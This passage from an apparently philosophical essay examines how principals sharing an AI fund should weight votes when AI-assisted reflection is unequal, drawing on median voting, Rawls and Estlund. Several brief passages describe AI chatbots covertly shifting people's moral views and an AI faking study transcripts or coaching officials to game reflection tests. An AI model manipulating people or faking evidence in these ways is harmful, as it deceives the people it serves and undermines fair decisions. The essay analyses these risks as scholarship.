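There is little evidence from outside this group, and it is indirect. *AI and My Values* (2026) tested whether a language model could work out people's values from casual conversations. The model's profiles correlated moderately with those from a standard questionnaire (about 0.58), but when participants compared the two without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire's profile represented them better. MGE asks people to correct their cards, which should help, but the study is a reason not to assume that a chat reveals what someone values.

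The 500 participants also did not see the graph in use. *Wise AI*, a small grant proposal by Klingefjord, described fine-tuning an open model as the next step. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

### Evidence that someone has reflected

MGE evaluates values without considering how people came to hold them. Principals who want to reward reflection itself would need evidence that it took place, and a principal with better AI can fabricate most of that evidence.

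A procedure could start by testing what officials from each state know about forests and vaccines, before and after three months of study. The test would at least catch false beliefs, which matters because people in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell an AI's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. But a state with a strong AI system could have it predict the questions and coach its officials on those alone. If the principals reward improvement, officials could also deliberately do badly on the first test.

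The ability to state the opposing case is harder to acquire by cramming. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological Turing test, which you pass if judges cannot distinguish your account of a view you reject from a real believer's. A written version is now almost useless because a chatbot can produce the account. A supervised interview is more useful, though a principal could rehearse for weeks with an AI that plays the examiner. Such rehearsal would at least expose the principal to the other side's best arguments, but barristers also practise their opponents' arguments before a trial without becoming any less committed to their client.

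Time spent with balanced material is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to fake. An AI agent can open every document and leave a long transcript of thoughtful questions without the minister taking part. Even an honest record reflects resources as much as effort, since a small state may have nobody to spare for three months of reading. Somebody also has to decide what counts as balanced. The AI thinking partners in Rahman and colleagues' experiment moved people towards personal concerns even though they recommended nothing.

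Stability looks more promising. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) explains that a change of moral view that soon disappears is hard to distinguish from public compliance, in which people adjust their answers to please somebody while privately thinking as before. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) treats instability as a problem for computational methods of eliciting moral views in general. Examiners could therefore test a revised view by asking again after some weeks and presenting new arguments.

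A lasting change in someone's views may still be the work of a manipulator. Teng and colleagues deliberately shifted moral ratings with a chatbot, and the ratings were still shifted two weeks later. A principal can also easily fake stability by keeping a record of what it said and repeating it, with an AI to answer each new argument. A stability test has trouble with honest people too, because someone who reflects well should change their mind when they hear a good new argument, while a stubborn person who never reflected will pass easily. To mark the answers correctly, examiners would have to decide which arguments were good, so the principals would again be trusting somebody's judgment about values.

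Examiners could make all four tests harder to fake by choosing people at random on the day and questioning them in person without devices. This suits a state with millions of citizens, but it doesn't help when the principal is a single person or a small company, because everyone who might be chosen can prepare.

### The median and the limits of honest voting

Principals can be dishonest about what they want and about how they came to want it. The first kind of dishonesty has a good solution. Suppose five principals share the fund, each with one vote, and their positions are 0.2 (B), 0.3 (E), 0.4 (D), 0.6 (A) and 0.7 (C). If they used the average, 0.44, nature would get 44. They could instead use the median, the middle position, which is D's. The table shows what happens if A misreports its position and the others are honest.

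| Position A reports | Nature's share under the average | Nature's share under the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 44 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 40 |
| 0 | 32 | 30 |

A wants 60, so it gains by exaggerating under the average. Exaggerating has no effect under the median, because A is already above it. A can move the median only by reporting a position below 0.4, which moves the result further from what A wants. The same reasoning applies to every principal and to a weighted median, the position at which the running total of weights, counted from the lowest position, first passes half.

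The argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each principal has one favourite split and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. The utilities in the fund have this shape. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, for such preferences, any rule that uses only the principals' reported favourites, treats everyone alike and never rewards misreporting must select the median of those favourites and some positions fixed in advance.

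A fixed vote is useful when there are only two principals, because neither of them holds a middle position. Suppose A and B add a fixed vote at 0.5. With A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, nature gets 50. If A moves to 0.6 and reports it honestly, nature still gets 50, so A is no longer penalized for honest revision. However, the principals have to agree on the fixed vote, and it decides the result whenever their positions lie on either side of it.

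The median achieves this honesty by ignoring most of what principals learn. A can move from 0.8 to 0.6, or B from 0.2 to 0, with no effect on the fund. Klingefjord and colleagues reject medians of values for a similar reason, saying such a median would select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

A median does not protect against false claims of having reflected if those claims earn extra weight. Suppose the five principals agree that anyone who has reflected counts double, and A and C say that they have. There are now seven votes, the middle one is A's, and nature gets 60 instead of 40. A reported its position truthfully, but the result would be the same if it had lied about reflecting.

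Giving a position more weight can move a median or an average towards that position or leave the result unchanged, but it can't move the result away. So under either rule, a principal loses nothing by claiming to have reflected. If B, D and E make the same claim, all five weights are equal again and the fund returns to 40. Many of the claims would probably be sincere, since people in Hobbhahn and Landgrebe's survey rated their own reflection highly.

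The principals could discourage false claims of reflection by testing claimants and cutting the weight of those who fail. If passing raises a principal's weight by as much as failing lowers it, a claim is worth making whenever the chance of passing is above one half. Suppose A has not reflected, but its AI can coach it to pass 80% of the time. B has spent a year in honest thought but, with no coach and few staff, would pass only 40% of the time. Under this rule, A will take the test and B will not.

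## Does fairness require equal means of reflection before weights change?

If one principal can pay for a coach and another cannot, a test of their reflection mostly measures how much money they have. The obvious fix is to give every principal the same help before any weights change. Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar demand in politics, that citizens need equal means of influence as well as equal votes. Someone who rejects equal help as a requirement for a shared AI could instead require a decent minimum, allow weights to be reconsidered however much help people have had, or refuse to let reflection change weights at all.

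### Equal means first

Rawls wanted citizens' political rights to be about equally useful to them, as well as equal in law. He called this the fair value of the political liberties. Peter's *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma* quotes Rawls's standard that people who are "similarly gifted and motivated" should have roughly the same chance of influencing government policy, whatever their economic and social class. The standard allows influence to differ with talent and effort. B would therefore have a complaint if it could not afford a good AI adviser, but not if its ministers had one and neglected to use it. Sharp and colleagues compare AI agents to what Rawls called primary goods, the all-purpose means that people need whatever they want from life.

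Krishnamurthy (2012), in *Reconceiving Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, argues that Rawls's citizens would insist on the fair value of political liberty because they have an interest in forming their own view of what is worth pursuing and in being able to revise it if it is mistaken. Someone who does not yet have access to AI-assisted reflection has the same interest but lacks the means to act on it.

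Krishnamurthy thinks Rawls's argument from this interest to democratic rights fails, and she offers others. One is that people who help make a decision come to see it as partly theirs and comply willingly, and this sense of ownership is stronger when their influence is equal. She imagines a government of men that must listen to women's objections, reply conscientiously and make changes where necessary. The women influence its decisions but have less reason to see them as their own than if they had an equal say. B would be in a similar position if A had gained extra weight through better AI and then consulted B politely. A should worry about this too, because a shared target lasts only while the principals uphold it. But her argument rests on how Rawls's citizens conceive of themselves, not on evidence about behaviour, and it concerns members of one society, not states that might leave.

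The political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson ask for more than Rawls does. According to Peter, their standard of equal opportunity of political influence rules out asymmetries that unfairly advantage or disadvantage anyone, and it requires each citizen to have the personal resources to take part effectively, including basic cognitive skills and the capacity to form authentic preferences. People often adapt to bad circumstances by learning to want less, so B might ask for little conservation only because it has never been able to afford any. Giving B the same AI subscription as A would not meet this standard, because, as Sharp and colleagues point out, people with different skills and equipment get unequal results from identical agents. B would also need trained staff, good data, and ministers with time to think.

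Peter objects that such a demanding standard settles in advance some of the questions that people were supposed to deliberate about. Suppose a government makes a certain school programme a precondition of equal participation. A minority that considers the programme biased against its culture will find it harder to say so, because the programme is no longer up for debate. The principals of the fund might agree that B is equally equipped once it has completed a course with an AI adviser. If the course treats a forest as a source of timber and carbon credits, B's objection to that comes too late. A shorter list of means, such as the same adviser, data and number of months, settles fewer questions in advance but leaves more of the real inequality in place. Peter sees reasons to favour a shorter list, and thinks people should be able to challenge the conditions while they deliberate.

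Requiring strict equality also has a practical problem. AI systems keep improving, and the principal with more money will usually get new systems first, so the principals may never have equal means. Any principal that likes the present weights could also block a change by choosing not to catch up.

### Enough for everyone

A minimum standard avoids that problem. The principals would agree on what a serious attempt at reflection takes, such as accurate data, an adviser that works well in the principal's language, some months of staff time, and a chance to question the other side's experts. Once every principal has had that much, one that buys more does nothing wrong.

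The best argument for guaranteeing everyone minimum means of reflection, rather than equal means, comes from Estlund, a critic of equal resources. *Political Quality* (2000) answers the claim that justice requires equal influence because some citizens lack the means to understand their own values. Estlund agrees that this lack is unjust but denies that the injustice depends on what others have. One person's better self-understanding doesn't worsen anyone else's. If someone's reflection is too shallow, the remedy is to improve it, and restricting other people's reflection would not help.

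This argument is convincing about reflection but not about weights. Estlund himself distinguishes a citizen's input, the absolute amount she contributes to politics, from her influence, which is her share of the total. Suppose the principals set weights in proportion to hours of serious reflection, and A has done 100 hours and B 20. B's weight is 1/6. Then both get better AI, and A does 500 hours while B does 50. B now understands its values better than before, but its weight has fallen to 1/11. A minimum protects late reflectors only if reflection above the minimum earns no extra weight.

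Negotiation also needs a different standard from reflection, because B's agent gets worse results when A's agent improves. While principals examine their values, the standard should therefore be a minimum level of AI help, regardless of what others have. The negotiation that follows calls for something closer to equality.

### Going ahead without a condition

Waiting for B to reflect harms some people, including patients who need medicine this year. In Levine and colleagues' model, an AI should use a method of reaching agreement that takes more resources only if the expected improvement in the agreement outweighs the extra resources. Actual negotiation among the affected people is the most accurate method the paper describes, and it usually takes the most resources. By the same reasoning, the principals should wait for B only if the value of knowing B's considered view outweighs the harm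 from the delay.

Equality can also make reflection worse. Estlund compares a debate in which one side speaks for sixty minutes and the other for fifty with a debate in which each side gets two minutes. The second is equal, but someone trying to make up her mind would learn more from the first. If the only way to equalise reflection is to bar A from using its better adviser, the principals end up with equally shallow views and the shared AI ends up with a worse target.

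He accepts only some inequalities, because people with far more influence tend to slant the system in their own favour, sometimes without realising it. He argues that a departure from equality can improve decisions only if everyone's input rises, and even then the gap may be too wide. A surcharge is one way to raise everyone's input. Suppose A starts with 100 hours and B with 20. If A buys 40 more hours of expert AI help and pays a surcharge that buys B 20 more, A has 140 hours and B has 40. B's share of the hours rises from 17% to 22%, although the gap grows from 80 hours to 100.

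The strongest reply is that some goods are positional, meaning their value to you depends on how much of them other people have. *Levelling down* means making the better-off worse off without directly giving anyone anything, and it usually looks pointless. *Priority and Position* sets out the argument that positional goods are an exception, because the worse-off can gain only if the better-off lose. An abstract in the Crooked Timber blog post *More on Positional Goods* (2004) adds that levelling down may also make a competition fairer. It also includes the caveat that many goods have both positional and non-positional value, so equalising them can leave some people worse off overall.

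AI-assisted reflection can benefit principal A in two ways. It helps A understand what it wants, which takes nothing from principal B, and it may help A claim a larger share of a fixed total of weight, which reduces B's share by the same amount. Limiting A's reflection would destroy the first benefit to prevent the second. The principals can prevent the second directly by refusing to give anyone more weight for reflecting.

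Estlund's argument also does not support giving extra weight to people who have thought harder. He defends unequal spending on political argument alongside equal votes, and the extra weight would require comparing people's wisdom, which he rejects.

### Weights that never reward reflection

If the principals fix their weights and let anyone revise a position at any time, unequal AI help cannot reduce B's weight. No principal has to prove that it has reflected, so the principals need no examiners. Those who reflect early can still gain influence by giving reasons. *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* describes the view, common among theorists of deliberation, that each speaker's influence on public debate should match the strength of her reasons. With fixed weights, A gains influence through good reasons when B accepts them and changes its position.

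But a stronger AI can still affect the outcome when weights are equal. Suppose A's persuasive system moves B from 0.2 to 0.5. Nature's share rises from 40 to 55. If B had stayed at 0.2, A would have needed a weight of 7/8 to get the same result. Persuading B helps A more than the increase to 2/3 that A might have asked for, and nothing in the contract prevents such persuasion. The same work cites the worry that people with little influence in public discussion are less likely to see their interests advanced, even when their votes are equal.

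Fixed weights also make an old injustice harder to correct if the original weights reflected who was most powerful when the principals signed. A narrower rule would exclude only reflection as a reason to change weights and allow other reasons, such as a new member or a large change in population, but it would still penalize honest revision.

*One Person, at Least One Vote?* quotes a passage in which Rawls compares the state to a ship and says that plural voting "may be perfectly just" if political liberties really are subordinate to the passengers' other freedoms. His demand for the fair value of the political liberties concerns the means of influence, so it supports subsidising B's reflection more firmly than it supports never changing a weight.

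### Principals who refuse, or who cannot reflect

A religious community might refuse AI help, or refuse to question its central beliefs at all. It would be strange to delay the reopening until it gives in. Estlund points out that a citizen is not mistreated when inequality results from her own free choice not to use the influence available to her, and the same should apply to reflection. The other principals owe the community an offer of help, and if it declines, it keeps its weight and its position.

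The choice is free only if the offer suits the people who receive it. A community that objects to machines might gladly accept money to bring its own scholars together for a year. The equivalent of A's AI budget would then be money rather than software. Peter notes that a demanding standard of equality would have to account for every way in which a religious practice helps or hinders political participation, a possibly endless list. A budget that each principal can spend on reflection as it likes avoids the need for such a list.

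Refusal can also be sensible. Forethought's essay on convergence warns that some ideas may spread so effectively that considering one makes a person likely to adopt it, and that such ideas may then discourage any further change. Someone who suspects that a powerful adviser could lead her to adopt such an idea has a non-dogmatic reason to refuse. A principal might also refuse to stall for time, so the offer needs a deadline, after which the reopening goes ahead.

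Some principals will accept the help, think for a year, and keep their original view. Any rule that treats change as the sign of reflection will misjudge them. If B studies the evidence and stays at 0.2, it has reflected as much as A, which moved, but A's reflection is easier to see. A condition on reopening should therefore depend on the help each principal has received, regardless of whether its view changed.

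Future people, young children and animals cannot accept an offer of AI-assisted reflection. Forethought observes that much past moral progress came about because mistreated groups protested and organised on their own behalf, which chickens and future people cannot do. AI systems could one day have interests too, and their makers might design them never to complain. A rule that weights may change only after everyone affected has reflected would therefore block every change. The principals could appoint a trustee for absent parties, but the trustee would have to forecast what those parties would want. That forecast would be as uncertain as A's forecast of B, and nobody could correct it soon. It seems better to protect absent parties from irreversible decisions than to guess their position on every ordinary one.

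### When everyone has the same adviser

Suppose A and B have equal means of reflection because they use the same AI adviser for the same number of months. The adviser happens to say a lot about patients and little about forests, and each principal moves 0.2 towards medicine. The share A gives nature falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and B's falls from 0.2 to 0, so nature's share of the fund drops from 40 to 20. Neither principal has gained an advantage and their weights are equal, but the company that trained the adviser has redirected a fifth of the fund from nature to medicine.

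An equality condition compares the principals with each other, so it cannot reveal a bias that affects them all. Using a variety of AI advisers might help, but Forethought expects that people who begin with similar values could end up far apart if their advisers differ in training and personality, and the principals could not easily tell how much of their new disagreement was their own. Advisers that differ enough may also be hard to find. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, assistants from three competing companies moved people in similar directions.

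A better check would be for each principal to divide a random sample of its citizens into groups. One group would use the common adviser, another would use a different AI, and a third would study the same evidence with human moderators. If the groups reached different conclusions, the method of reflection would be influencing the outcome. This check would not show which group was right, and it would miss any bias in the evidence they all read, but a state of modest means could carry it out.

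### Arrangements for the meantime

The principals do not have to choose one of these principles in full before the AI can act. Several practical arrangements are compatible with more than one of them:

| Arrangement | What late reflectors gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, free revision of positions | Their weights cannot shrink | Persuasion continues, and unfair starting weights remain |
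| No reopening until everyone reaches a minimum | Time and help | Whoever likes the present terms can stall |
| Provisional weights with a review date | A mistake lasts for one term | They may be no better equipped at the review |
| A common, publicly funded adviser | Help of the same quality | One bias reaches everyone |
| Disclosure of each side's AI help | A chance to discount or copy it | It supplies no help |
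| Early reflectors must share their arguments | The reasons, at little cost | The early reflector chooses what to share |
| Part of the resources held in reserve | Their later views can still count | Some choices cannot wait or be divided |

Provisional terms have a good precedent in Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought describes how its members began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They started negotiating permanent terms after five years, and those terms came into force four years later. As that delay shows, new terms may take effect long after a review date, so the rules for the period in between matter a great deal. A gains by prolonging the talks if it holds a provisional weight of 2/3 until the principals agree on something else, whereas B gains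 by prolonging them if A's extra weight lapses unless everyone renews it.

Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. This would let future people reopen an agreement, but 19 years is a very long time in AI development. Forethought suggests that an agreement's term could instead end after a certain amount of computation. The principals of a shared AI would then review the agreement sooner if AI progress sped up, although a principal short of staff would have fewer months to prepare.

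A public adviser resembles public funding of election campaigns, which Krishnamurthy supports because it gives rich and poor more equal influence. The principals would have to run it jointly; otherwise, whichever one ran it would control the others' reflection. They would also have to decide whether anyone may buy extra help. A ban would be hard to enforce and would bring back the two-minute debate, while a surcharge on extra help could pay for the public adviser.

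Disclosure would be easier. Each side would say which AI systems it used, who made them, what instructions they had, and whether the system that advised it will also negotiate for it. B could then ask for the same system or treat A's new conclusions with more caution. In the Hong Kong experiment, disclosure would have exposed the hidden instructions that shifted people's moral ratings. It would not expose a tendency that a company had trained into a model without noticing. A side that answered honestly might also arouse more suspicion than one that lied.

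Requiring early reflectors to share their arguments, as Lafont would, also tests A's claim that B would agree on reflection. But that claim could still be true if A fails to persuade B quickly, because A might have a sound argument that B lacks the background to follow in a week. Forethought compares explaining a conclusion reached over a very long reflection to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. A might also hand over a brief that a persuasive AI had written to win, which B could not safely judge without an adviser of its own. Sharing arguments therefore works best if B also gets a minimum level of help.

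### Holding part of the fund in reserve

None of these measures determines how to divide the fund before B has reflected. A and B can avoid some of the difficulty by spending only part of it now. Suppose they spend half at nature's present 40% share, which gives nature 20 and medicine 30, and keep the other 50 until B has had time and help to reflect. If B moves to 0.5, nature's eventual share is 55, so nature gets 35 of the reserve and medicine gets 15. If B moves to 0, nature's eventual share is 30, so nature gets 10 of the reserve and medicine gets 40.

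The calculation has to cover the whole fund. If the principals applied the 55% share to the reserve alone, nature would get 27.5 more and end with 47.5, still 7.5 short of the eventual split, because the first round would still distort the result.

Spending less now keeps more results possible:

| Spent now, at 40% for nature | Nature gets now | Held in reserve | Nature's possible final totals |
|---|---|---|---|
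| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 75 | 30 | 25 | 30 to 55 |
| 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 to 70 |
| 33.3 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 13.3 to 80 |

A reserve of 25 is just enough for the two cases above. If A is at 0.6 and B might end up anywhere, the eventual split could be anything from 30 to 80. To cover that range, the principals could spend only a third of the fund now.

A reserve also removes most of the accuracy argument for giving A extra weight in the meantime. If A had a weight of 2/3 in the first round, nature would get 23.3 of the first 50. Its final total could still be either 30 or 55, so the extra weight would change only the order of spending.

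Waiting costs something, and the fund's own utility function shows how much is worth paying. Suppose the right position turns out to be 0.55 and the principals have already spent everything at 40. Their loss, compared with spending 55 on nature, is

0.55 ln(55/40) + 0.45 ln(45/60) ≈ 0.046

With logarithmic utility, this mistake is equivalent to losing about 4.5% of the fund and dividing the rest correctly. If the right position is 0.30, the equivalent loss is 2.1%. If the two positions are equally likely, the average loss is about 3.3%. A reserve of 50 is therefore worth holding only if waiting reduces its value by less than about 6.6%. Its value could fall if, for instance, vaccine prices rise or part of a forest burns. A reserve of 25 breaks even at about 13%, because less money is exposed to the delay. In this example the smaller reserve is better, unless B's move might be larger than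 expected.

The method fails when the choice cannot be divided into small pieces. If the forest that matters most is for sale only as a whole, for 60, and the principals have already spent half the fund on other things, the remaining 50 will not buy it, however firmly B comes to want it. The method also fails if reflection leads both principals to value the two causes linearly. At a weighted average of 0.4 for nature, the AI would put the first 50 entirely into medicine. If the average later rose to 0.55, the right allocation would be all 100 to nature, but only 50 would be left.

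Some choices also cannot wait. If a logging company will clear the forest this year, holding the money in reserve means losing the forest. Preferring whichever mistake can be undone doesn't always settle the choice. The principals could buy the forest and sell it later if B objected, but next year's money can't save patients who die this year. A principal that knows the rule will also describe its own cause as the irreversible one. When both losses are permanent, the principals need a rule for weights now, and equal weights on their present positions at least don't require anyone to predict what position B will eventually reach.

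The agreement also has to specify what happens to the reserve if the later talks fail. Suppose the default is to spend it at the old 40% share, and B's position moves to 0%. A prefers 40% to the 30% that equal weights would now give, so A can gain by stalling. A default of equal weights applied to the latest stated positions would remove this incentive to stall, but there would still be an incentive to misstate a position.

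Time is of little use to B without help, so the principals can pay for B's reflection from the reserve. The same calculation gives an upper limit on that spending. If learning where B will end up saves the equivalent of 3.3% of the fund on average, and waiting has no downside, they should be willing to spend up to about 3 of their 100 units to find out.
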